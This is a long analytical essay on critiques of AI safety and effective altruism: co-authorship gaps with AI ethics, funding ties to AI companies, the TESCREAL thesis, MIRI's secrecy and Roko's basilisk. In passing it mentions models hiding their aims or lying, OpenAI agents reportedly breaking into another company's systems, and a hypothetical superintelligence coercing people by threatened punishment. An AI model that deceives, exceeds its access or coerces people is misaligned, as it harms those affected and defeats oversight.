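Other researchers work on what they call AI ethics, mainly the harm that existing systems do through bias, discrimination and unaccountable decisions. Some of them complain that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Safety researchers sometimes answer that demands for justice are too vague to build into a program.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors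 by adding up the scores of their papers, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people on the same side. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. It may seem odd that the total is higher than either of its parts, but a collaboration across the divide counts once in the total and once against each side. Out of every 100 collaborations, these figures imply that about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 crossed over. On the same figures, safety researchers supply about 55 percent of the partners and ethics researchers 45 percent. If everyone had chosen partners without regard to side, the share within a side would have been

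0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 51 percent

The divide is large but less dramatic than 83 percent sounds, because about half of all collaborations would stay within a side by chance.

Another reason for caution is that the three percentages fit together only if there are just two sides, yet 51 percent of these authors had a mixed record. Those with mixed records must have been left out of the calculation or assigned to a side. The method also builds in some of the separation it measures, because an author's side depends on their papers and co-authors share papers. Two students who write two pure safety papers together, and nothing else, automatically count as safety researchers who collaborate within their own side.

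Roytburg and Miller also say that contact between the sides depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-authorship chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 52.9 percent, and removing these authors damaged the shuffled network about as badly as the real one. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with the dispute, because prolific authors connect people in any network of this kind.

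More tellingly, only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other in the network, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were shuffled. By this measure, the gap is real but moderate.

The study provides little evidence about rationalists or effective altruists in particular, because Roytburg and Miller did not record who belonged to either movement and left out preprints and forum posts, where members publish much of their work. Their results are about researchers who present papers at conferences, many of whom may have no connection with LessWrong.

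### Two camps or many views

Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas argued in 2023 that views on AI are plural, and that dividing people into a safety camp and an ethics camp encourages hostility between them. The large share of authors with a mixed record supports this, but that share also depends on the method, because one ethics keyword in a long list of safety papers is enough to make an author "mixed". Maps of co-authorship also miss people who hold views from both camps but have never written a paper with the other side.

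In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) identify four ways people deal with the tension between AI ethics and AI safety researchers: confronting the other side, ignoring it, working separately but peacefully, and "critical bridging", which means looking for problems the two sides can work on together. For example, both sides need to see what happens inside a neural network, ethics researchers so that companies can explain why a program refused someone a loan, and safety researchers so that they can tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

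People who fear human extinction also criticize each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2026 he argued in the magazine AI Frontiers that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful machines. Critics who treat the field as one camp therefore group Hendrycks with the people he accuses.

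### Who pays for the research

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the field's main grantmaker soon after it started an AI programme under Karnofsky. Campos and Schiff report that it had given $330 million by 2023, and they think the importance of this money is hard to exaggerate. The grants paid for conferences, fellowships, university research and new organisations, and supported MIRI. The total does not show what share of all funding came from one source, but most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

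A more recent figure comes from *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile article in Pirate Wires, which says that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. This total is not a measure of AI safety spending, because effective altruists also fund malaria nets and animal welfare.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement promises to help distant strangers but increasingly funds its own members. It notes that Manifund, a grantmaker in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. The complaint is strongest for grants that pay members to recruit more members. It is weaker for AI research, since for years few people outside the movement wanted to study the dangers of superhuman machines. To show favouritism, a critic would have to compare applicants who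 got money with equally good ones who did not.

The ties to AI companies are easier to document. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* lists some of them. Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's largest funders, were early investors in Anthropic, and the company's founders have apparently pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Effective altruists can therefore join AI companies because they think AI safety is important, become wealthy as the companies grow in value, and give some of that wealth to organisations that check whether AI companies are behaving safely.

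OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to investigate how its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all kinds of charity, if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. He put that at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

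Torres warned in September 2026 that Anthropic's listing would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. The listing had taken place by late November, when Chen (2026) discussed what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years, in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. One commenter had asked Claude how likely this was and got an answer of 10 percent, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also heavily invested in AI.

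Suppose that five donors each have a 10 percent chance of losing most of their money. If their fortunes are unrelated, the chance that all five do so is

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

If they all own shares in the same companies, it is close to 1 in 10. So a field with several rich donors can be almost as fragile as a field with one. Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because a crash would probably mean that AI had stalled and that safety research was less urgent.

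### Whether the ties stop the movement from restraining the companies

Williams thinks that effective altruism is too close to the AI industry to stop it and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

Shares in AI companies create an obvious conflict of interest. If it distorts community members' opinions, it is more likely to distort what they want done about the danger of AI than how serious they think the danger is. An effective altruist with a fortune in Anthropic shares risks little of it by saying that AI might kill everyone, but much more by saying that the government should shut Anthropic down.

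Pledging the shares to charity does not remove the conflict of interest. A founder who has pledged 80 percent of a fortune gains less personally when the share price rises, but the causes they care about gain more. Someone who sincerely wants to save lives could find that more tempting than personal wealth.

Defenders of the ties say that people who worry about safety are better inside the leading companies than outside them. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic came out of a tradition of safety research, unlike competitors such as Meta. Critics say that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI helped the company speed up the development of AI. Moskovitz and others have replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly later or earlier, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say in the company's approach to safety.

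The reply about the grant is plausible, but both halves need evidence. If the money was too small to affect OpenAI's progress, it may also have been too small to buy much influence. The grant could still have been worthwhile if it came with a say in OpenAI's decisions that other donors would not have used to promote safety. Finding out would require identifying decisions that OpenAI made differently because of the grant.

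The actions of the movement's donors do not fit a simple version of Williams's charge. Tallinn invested in Anthropic but also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Open Philanthropy funded some of the work of MIRI, whose leaders want to stop the companies altogether. But Good Ventures no longer funds projects connected with the rationalists, who include many of the people keenest to stop the companies. It may have had other reasons, but its decision leaves the companies' harshest critics with one fewer rich donor. Political opponents, meanwhile, accuse the movement of running a paid network to slow AI down.

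### What funding can show about research

Nobody can tell whether an experiment is sound from who paid for it. If a researcher trains a model, shows that it lies in certain circumstances and publishes the code, other people can run the code and will get the same results, whoever paid for the work.

Funding can distort a whole field without making any single paper wrong. Suppose 100 equally careful teams want to study AI models. Fifty have ideas that would reveal dangers, and fifty have ideas that would show a feared danger to be unlikely. A donor who is worried about AI funds 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Now 80 percent of the published papers report dangers, compared with 50 percent under an even-handed donor. Even if every paper is true, a reader who checks them all will get the wrong impression, because the unfunded studies are missing.

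Concentrated funding is a good reason to ask what is missing from the literature. It also makes it harder to count a foundation's supporters, because ten organisations that depend on its money are not ten independent judges of its strategy. The remedy is to fund researchers who expect to reach different conclusions and see whether they do.

A group's funding matters more when outsiders cannot test its claims, as when it investigates a company's private records and readers have to trust its summary. In Redwood's case, it is unclear which way funding would bias the report. A foundation whose donor had invested in Anthropic might like to see Anthropic's rival embarrassed, while donors who own shares across the industry might prefer a reassuring report. Readers should know about both possibilities, but neither is evidence that Redwood got anything wrong.

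### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres look much further back for the source of the field's ideas. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for seven ideologies, while Torres was editing a series of articles called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century". They set out the full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024.

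| Ideology | Central idea |
| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to gain new or better abilities, from much longer lives to a sense like a bat's echolocation |
| Extropianism | An optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism, which began in the late 1980s |
| Singularitarianism | Machines more intelligent than humans will transform the world, and people should help to bring this about |
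| Cosmism | Humans should merge with machines and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, using probability theory and knowledge of biases |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Protecting people who may live in the far future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build an "artificial general intelligence" when nobody can test one the way engineers test a bridge or a program that reads X-rays. Engineers can run those tests because they know what the bridge or program is supposed to do, but an artificial general intelligence is supposed to do everything. Their answer is that much of the motivation comes from values rooted in the eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded.

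Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanists kept the early eugenicists' aim of improving the human species but hoped to reach it with technology instead of by controlling who had children. In their account, the other ideologies grew out of transhumanism or attracted many of the same people, and kept some of its assumptions, especially that intelligence is what makes people valuable and can be measured on a single scale. Their followers expect a utopia if superhuman AI goes well and an apocalypse if it goes badly, and either prospect makes AI seem like the most important thing in the world. Gebru and Torres conclude that discriminatory attitudes from eugenics survive in the new movement. In their view, companies build systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, and use the language of safety to avoid being held responsible. They want researchers to build systems with defined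 tasks instead.

### Where the history holds up

Some of this history is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Campos and Schiff, who do not accuse anyone of eugenics, also trace the first AI safety organisations to transhumanism, and say that Bostrom spent more than a decade discussing such subjects with MIRI's members on mailing lists. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email about intelligence that he had sent to one of those lists, the Extropians', in the 1990s. In his book *Superintelligence*, he considers whether selecting embryos could make future generations cleverer.

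Transhumanism's link to effective altruism is weaker. Effective altruism's founders drew on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should do much more for the poor, and on attempts to measure which charities work. Neither came from transhumanism. Many rationalists and transhumanists joined later and brought their interest in AI with them. Tracing all seven movements to one origin leaves out these other sources, as well as Turing's and Good's much earlier warnings about AI.

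Another difficulty with treating the seven as one movement is that the label groups Goertzel, who wrote a manifesto for cosmism, with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whom he attacked for wanting to entrust AI to a small elite. Yudkowsky wants to ban the machines that Goertzel is trying to build. Gebru and Torres can answer that both men assume such machines would decide the fate of the world, and that this is enough to make them part of one tradition. But if the same ideology leads some people to build AI and others to demand a ban, it does little to explain why companies build it. Companies also build it because they expect to make money.

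Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, asks whether the label is informative and describes what it covers as "a loosely connected group of beliefs". James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further in a reply for a transhumanist think tank. They called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles, and they defended a left-wing tradition of enthusiasm for technology. Hughes has spent much of his career promoting transhumanism, so he has a stake in its reputation, but anyone who reads these philosophies can see that their principles conflict. The term "conspiracy theory" is partly unfair, because Gebru and Torres's argument about inherited assumptions does not require anyone to have plotted anything. In its guide to the paper for general readers, Globaia adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the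 views described, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to the ideologies.

### From origins to present claims

Even a perfect account of where these ideas came from would not show that AI is safe, or that people who fear it are racists. To infer either would be the genetic fallacy. Modern statistics is a good comparison. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also introduced the idea of correlation. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, also supporters of eugenics, developed many of the significance tests that scientists now use. Roytburg and Miller used significance tests to measure the gap between safety and ethics research, and nobody thinks Fisher's politics taint their results.

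History can still help people decide which assumptions to check. If early eugenicists thought a single scale could rank everyone's mind, and Bostrom's readers picture AI as a point far above Einstein on the same scale, it is reasonable to ask whether the argument that AI is dangerous depends on that scale. It does not, as the reply to Cegłowski's doubts about measuring intelligence showed, but an argument for breeding or engineering cleverer people might.

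### Race and the boundaries of "safety"

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) use the TESCREAL thesis to explain what AI safety researchers leave out. They argue that anti-Black racism is left out because of the field's intellectual roots, and that this is "not an accident". Like Gebru and Torres, they think people who speak for all of humanity often have only some of it in mind, an idea they take from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter.

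Researchers used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, none made it the main subject, and none named Black communities. Eleven percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

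These numbers are less surprising given the definitions. Each paper had to go into a single category. Ethics included discrimination, while safety included misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore normally count as ethics, regardless of its author's views on safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions were their main design decision.

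Papers about race are also rare elsewhere in computer science. Of the 254 found, 55 percent were at three ethics conferences. That leaves about 114 among the 67,582 papers at the large technical conferences, or 0.17 percent. At the same rate, 2,182 safety papers would include about four with race as their main subject. Finding none is a real but small shortfall, and the general neglect of race in computer science would explain most of it without any special inheritance from eugenics.

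Silva and Oduro also rely on Ahmed and colleagues, whose study appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as the paper by Gebru and Torres. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors as saying that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. The critics also share assumptions, journals and reading lists, so they may be an epistemic community by Ahmed's definition. Being one does not refute either the critics or the people they study.

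Silva and Oduro's best point does not depend on the intellectual history they trace. The leading AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities that would oblige them to add safeguards or stop. These typically cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people when it helps decide who gets a job or a home. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere, whose frameworks cover discrimination. A company might answer that other rules and teams deal with discrimination, and it could show this by publishing the level of unequal treatment at which it would withdraw a model.

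## Secrecy: published policies, documents and insiders' accounts

The academic studies rely mostly on public papers and grant records, whereas the charge of secrecy is about what people chose not to publish. Critics use "secrecy" to mean four things: keeping research private, forbidding discussion of an idea, making decisions in private, and playing down aims or affiliations. Each should be judged separately, because someone may be right to keep a dangerous discovery private and still be wrong to mislead a donor about what a donation pays for.

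### Research that MIRI kept private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Its staff would release a result only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected publication to make AI safer. AI researchers normally post their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had seen. The policy covered research and MIRI announced it publicly, whereas Goertzel had accused the institute of wanting to build AI in secret.

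In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) gave five reasons for MIRI's secrecy policy, only two of them about danger. The first three were practical. MIRI was in a hurry. Its half-formed ideas would be of little use to others, much as few scientists needed Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks once James Clerk Maxwell had turned their contents into equations. Researchers would also work faster if they did not have to justify their hunches to a wide audience. The other two reasons were that MIRI's ideas might help somebody build more powerful AI, and that its researchers thought more freely when they could put off worrying about that.

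Soares did not think he could tell in advance which ideas were dangerous. Some mathematics, such as interval arithmetic, only makes calculations more reliable. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower limit for each answer so that rounding errors cannot go unnoticed, but it does not make computers faster. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to inventing programs that can. If MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible, but if they were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the development of the machines that MIRI feared.

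He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get corrections from outsiders, and that other researchers would learn less from MIRI. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and said he was explaining his thinking, not offering an argument that ought to convince every rational person.

Biologists take information hazards seriously too. In 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board changed its advice after reading revised versions, and both papers came out in 2012. Scientists have a good reason to agree on rules for such cases instead of each deciding alone. Suppose that ten laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and that each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish.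 The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

This is an argument for caution, but also for independent review. The board that read the flu papers had not done the experiments, and it could change its mind in public. MIRI's staff judged their own results, so outsiders were poorly placed to tell them if they were being too careful.

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon. By December 2020 he thought it had "largely failed", according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). He was unsure whether the theory was flawed, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly. Outsiders could not easily help him find out which, because MIRI had not published the technical details.

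Secrecy may not have caused the failure. Most academics had ignored MIRI's work when it was public, and the few outsiders who followed it closely, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. The danger of publishing helped to justify the policy, but in hindsight publishing would probably have done little harm. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that engineers use to train neural networks. Soares had said that if neural networks were already close to human-level AI, MIRI's ideas were less likely to help anyone build AI sooner, and companies did go on to build very powerful systems out of neural networks. He could not have known this in 2018, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AI arrived soon.

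The policy continued after the project ended. Most of MIRI's other research in 2020 was also private by default, and MIRI warned that the work it did publish was unrepresentative of the rest. It could work this way partly because it did not depend on the public for money. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year, well over half of the donations it reported. In 2023 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication, which are harder to keep private.

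In an EA Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the past several years. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated how much it had withheld for safety reasons. The employee said MIRI did not publish a full list because it wanted to try odd projects without having to justify each one, and that donors who wanted a specific, known product should give it less. This may be a sensible way to run a research group, but this reason for not publishing a list is unrelated to information hazards.

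The employee also said that people at MIRI seemed to be about right when they estimated a project's chance of working. The research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but the employee still thought it had been the right bet. Donors could check the accuracy of the estimates if MIRI shared them, but otherwise they have to take MIRI's word that a failed project was a good bet.

### What former researchers said about it

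Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before it announced the policy. Taylor (2021) recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that research became very secretive after the leaders decided that human-level AI might be near. She published her account after a former member of Leverage Research, another San Francisco Bay Area organisation, described her own experiences there.

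Taylor recalls a rule that researchers should not even ask what their colleagues were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She also says that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion of the subject would make AI arrive sooner. Nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but she found it hard to complain about the limits on what she could say because they also applied to her complaints.

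Taylor had a psychotic breakdown in October 2017. She attributes it partly to spending more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that simple acts, such as writing a blog post, could destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that she had left out the influence of a circle of MIRI's critics she belonged to, though he said he did not have hard evidence for all of this. Taylor disputed his explanation point by point in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). By then her first post had fallen from more than 200 points to 61 in LessWrong's voting, while his comment stood at 382. Although the votes show whom readers believed, they are not evidence of what made her ill. How secretive MIRI was is a separate question that people who were there could answer.

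A researcher who had worked at MIRI for almost the same period agreed that it had become more secretive. But this person did not remember any ban on knowing, at least in broad terms, what colleagues were doing, and thought the main worry had been a race between the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Soares said this roughly matched his own memory. He believed that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she recalled, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations.

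Taylor's best argument in *Occupational Infohazards* is that the facts people needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary were themselves secret. This argument does not depend on anyone's memory. Governments have the same problem with their intelligence agencies, and many of them deal with it by letting a few outsiders, such as judges or members of parliament, see the secrets. A research group could similarly ask two or three trusted critics to read its private work and say publicly whether it needs to stay private.

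*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes a later example. In September 2022, Kwa joined a small team at MIRI mentored by Soares, who kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were too close to insights that could make AI more capable. Team members needed his permission to pass on anything he did tell them, but could share their own ideas freely.

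This rule was hard to follow because the purpose of the project was to learn to think as Soares did. If he suggested an approach to a problem and Kwa then noticed something new, the idea came from both of them. The team would have had to trace where every thought came from before telling anybody, and Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing at all. When they finally talked to a researcher outside the team, he found so many problems with their plan that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had known about them.

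Kwa did not think Soares had behaved unreasonably, given what Soares believed, and he also blamed his team's inexperience. He suggested working in public until the results become impressive, and only then going private. That would have suited his team, which had no breakthrough to protect. It would be riskier for a group whose first impressive result might also be its first dangerous one, but Kwa thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once.

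### Roko's basilisk

The best-known case of suppressed discussion began on 23 July 2010, when a LessWrong member called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that is otherwise kind but wants to have been built as soon as possible. It might punish everyone who knew that it could exist and did not help to create it, because people who expected the punishment would work harder. Reading about the idea would then put the reader in danger, since the threat can only influence people who have heard of it.

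Roko had borrowed from Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, in which agents who can predict each other's reasoning can cooperate without communicating. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for five years. He did not think the argument worked. Once the machine existed, it would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, and people today know far too little about such a machine for it to blackmail them. But Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky worried that another version of it might be sound.

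An information hazard is by definition true information, so an argument that Yudkowsky considered false did not qualify. He was guarding against a better argument that nobody had made. Roko's argument also had an easy reply. Another machine might just as well punish people who *had* helped to build the first one, and without a reason to expect one machine more than the other, the two threats cancel out. People have long answered Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God, similarly, by pointing out that there are many possible gods. The ban stopped members from posting such replies where a frightened reader was most likely to look for them.

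Most people who write about the ban now think it backfired. In 2014 Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". It has since inspired a play and a reference in the television series *Black Mirror*, and a joke about it brought Elon Musk and the singer Grimes together. The idea might have attracted some attention anyway, but the ban made it a much better story. The ban also misled outsiders about what members believed, because people naturally assume that nobody bans an idea they think is silly. The writer Gwern said that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously.

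A warning at the top of the page would have dealt with most of the known harm in this case, which was that some readers might find the idea distressing. *Occupational Infohazards* opens with such a warning and then discusses similar ideas at length. Still, it is easy to judge moderators unfairly in hindsight, because the ideas they suppress successfully never become famous. Taylor also describes how the excuse spread. An acquaintance told her about the circumstances of a suicide only after she had promised to keep them secret as an "infohazard". It took her years to notice that someone had used the term, which means dangerous knowledge, to keep people from asking how a person had died.

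### Decisions behind closed doors

"Doing EA Better", an anonymous critique from 2023, calls the movement's decisions centralised, opaque and unaccountable. These faults can occur separately, since a foundation could publish its reasons for every grant and still let one person make all the decisions. The charge of centralisation is the easiest to support, because most of Open Philanthropy's money came from one couple and Karnofsky openly defended giving a few people the most say in how to spend it.

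The evidence that funders punish criticism is weaker. The anonymous writers infer it from which projects get grants, the similar backgrounds of the people who award them, and the close friendships between donors and leading scholars. They admit that prominent funders have said they welcome disagreement, and they believe the funders are sincere. They still advise anyone who wants a grant not to appear to disagree with the movement's main beliefs. The advice may be prudent, but it rests on a guess about what funders would do. The funders hold the records of rejected applications that could test that guess.

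Some of the secrecy is ordinary privacy for applicants, who may not want their rivals to read their plans or their next employer to learn that a foundation turned them down. But a foundation can protect applicants and still be clear about how it chooses whom to fund and which of its staff are friends with the people it funds.

The most detailed account of pressure on critics comes from Zoe Cremer, who wrote "Democratising Risk" (2021) with Luke Kemp. The paper criticises what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. People who take this approach define a catastrophe as anything that would stop humanity from filling the cosmos with vast numbers of technologically advanced beings, and they rely mainly on experts and technology to prevent one. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of people to help decide which risks humanity should take.

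Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and her co-author had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They showed it to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to be sceptical, and published the 28th version. She said that many reviewers had judged the arguments on their merits and helped improve them, while others had replied that there was no techno-utopian approach, or that it was not dominant, and that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, these same critics then tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She said senior scholars had told the pair privately that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might lose the chance of funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources.

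Cremer added that she did not know whether this fear was justified. In her account, scholars expect funders to punish critics, but no funder does so. The fear could still do damage. If twenty scholars each withhold a criticism for fear of losing a grant, the funder never has to punish anyone and can still sincerely believe that it welcomes dissent.

The reviewers may also have advised against publishing simply because they thought the paper was bad. Some accused Cremer and Kemp of lacking rigour. Cremer thought the reviewers had demanded far more evidence than they would have from anyone defending the usual views. Her post does not name the reviewers or quote their comments, so readers cannot tell whether she was right.

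MacAskill, the movement's co-founder, answered that it pained him to read this, and offered to fund or otherwise encourage deep criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Other members praised his reply. Cremer had instead asked for protection for whistle-blowers, less dependence on a few rich donors, and openness about grants and about the private forum where the movement's leaders meet. She also wanted people to "stop classifying everything as info hazards". She later said that she had not persuaded the leaders to adopt any of her suggestions, and that they had congratulated themselves on holding an essay contest instead. The contest paid a generous $120,000 to 31 of its 341 entries, but the prizes did not give critics any say in decisions.

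One sceptical reader wondered what "democratic" could mean here, since most people do not care whether charity is effective and the most democratic choice might be to abandon effective altruism. Another suggested letting the people inside each charity vote, since they know the subject. Whistle-blower protection and published conflicts of interest are easier to defend, because they make leaders more accountable without anyone having to decide who should vote.

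### How far to trust the insiders

An insider's account deserves more trust if the insider saw the events, someone else independently confirms them, and the people criticised have had a chance to answer. The main claims differ considerably on these points.

| Claim | First-hand? | Corroborated? | Answered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI became more secretive by 2017 | Yes | Yes, by a former colleague | Soares largely agreed |
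| MIRI's researchers could not ask about each other's work | Yes | No, the colleague remembers it differently | Soares's memory is closer to the colleague's |
| Rules about sharing held back a MIRI team in 2022 and 2023 | Yes | Partly, by second-hand reports of similar complaints | Soares added his own perspective |
| Scholars tried to stop "Democratising Risk" | Yes | Partly, by anonymous writers | MacAskill sympathised, but the scholars are unnamed |
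| Funders punish deep criticism | No, critics infer it | Others report the same fear | Funders say they welcome criticism |

The first claim is close to settled, because Soares had a reason to deny it and did not. The fourth is harder to judge. "Doing EA Better" says that the paper caused a serious conflict at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge during 2021. This would be strong support if the anonymous writers saw the conflict themselves, but it only repeats the claim if they heard about it from Cremer or Kemp.

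Silence from the accused is weak evidence against them. Soares hesitated to answer Taylor because former employees might be afraid to complain if they expect the organisation to argue back. A manager with something to hide would also keep quiet, and readers usually cannot tell which motive is behind the silence.

First-hand witnesses are also much more reliable about what happened than about why. Taylor knows what people said to her and how it felt, but she is less able to say what would have happened at another employer, and she doubts that Google or a university would have been better for her.

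Defenders of the two communities point out that both publish unusually harsh criticism of themselves. Taylor and Kwa told their stories on LessWrong, Cremer and the anonymous writers posted theirs on the EA Forum, and at one count that forum had 490 posts filed under criticism. Few companies would let former staff do this on their own websites. Counting published complaints would therefore be an unfair way to compare the communities with other groups, because a group that silences its critics would come out best. But this openness is limited to the forums, and the people who award grants or decide which research to release can still be as secretive as they like.

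### Aims and affiliations

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) argues that effective altruism presents itself differently to the public and to insiders. In Gleiberman's account, newcomers heard mostly about global poverty, while core members had been concerned with superhuman AI and the far future from the beginning. "Strategic ambiguity" means choosing words that different audiences will understand differently. When effective altruists talk about "doing good", a new recruit may think of malaria nets while an insider thinks of preventing human extinction.

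The anti-poverty work is genuine. Effective altruists have spent very large sums on it, and Coefficient Giving still funds GiveWell's charities. Anyone who looked could also find the interest in AI, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and many others wrote about it in public. Gleiberman's argument may still be right, because a newcomer may not know where to look. Recruiting students with talk of malaria while planning to steer them into AI safety would be misleading even if every document were online.

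Another, innocent explanation is that people start with the easy cases, as a physics teacher explains pulleys before quantum mechanics without concealing anything. Internal advice on how to talk to newcomers would help to distinguish the two explanations. The charge would be fair if leaders told organisers to put off mentioning AI because it might scare people away, but not if they just thought that nets were a clearer example.

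Philosophers have an older version of this worry. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, suggested that it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. A moral view is "esoteric" if the people who hold it have reason to keep it from everyone else. Sebo (2024) suggests that effective altruism is partly esoteric. He argues that to do the most good, people must think indirectly and use that ultimate aim to choose more immediate ones. For example, a nurse who chose the job because it does a lot of good may do it better by thinking about the patients than by thinking about the total amount of good in the world.

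This kind of indirectness need not deceive anyone, since the nurse can explain it to any patient who asks. It becomes a problem when explaining the aim would defeat it, for example when a recruit would leave on hearing what the organisers most wanted. Sebo says the question is empirical and that he cannot fully answer it.

Critics accuse the leaders of Anthropic of playing down their ties to the movement. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that Time found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders. He adds that neither Dario Amodei, the chief executive, nor his sister Daniela, the president, has identified as an effective altruist. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. A critic on the EA Forum thought she was not being fully candid, because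 she is married to Karnofsky and her brother was one of the first 50 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge.

She may have been telling the truth about herself. Someone can give money away and marry an effective altruist without accepting the movement's philosophy, and the FTX fraud gave many people a reason to stop calling themselves effective altruists. People are also ordinarily entitled to keep their marriages and personal donations private. But the Amodeis have an interest in sounding distant from a movement that the Trump administration attacks by name, and their opponents have an interest in making the ties sound sinister.

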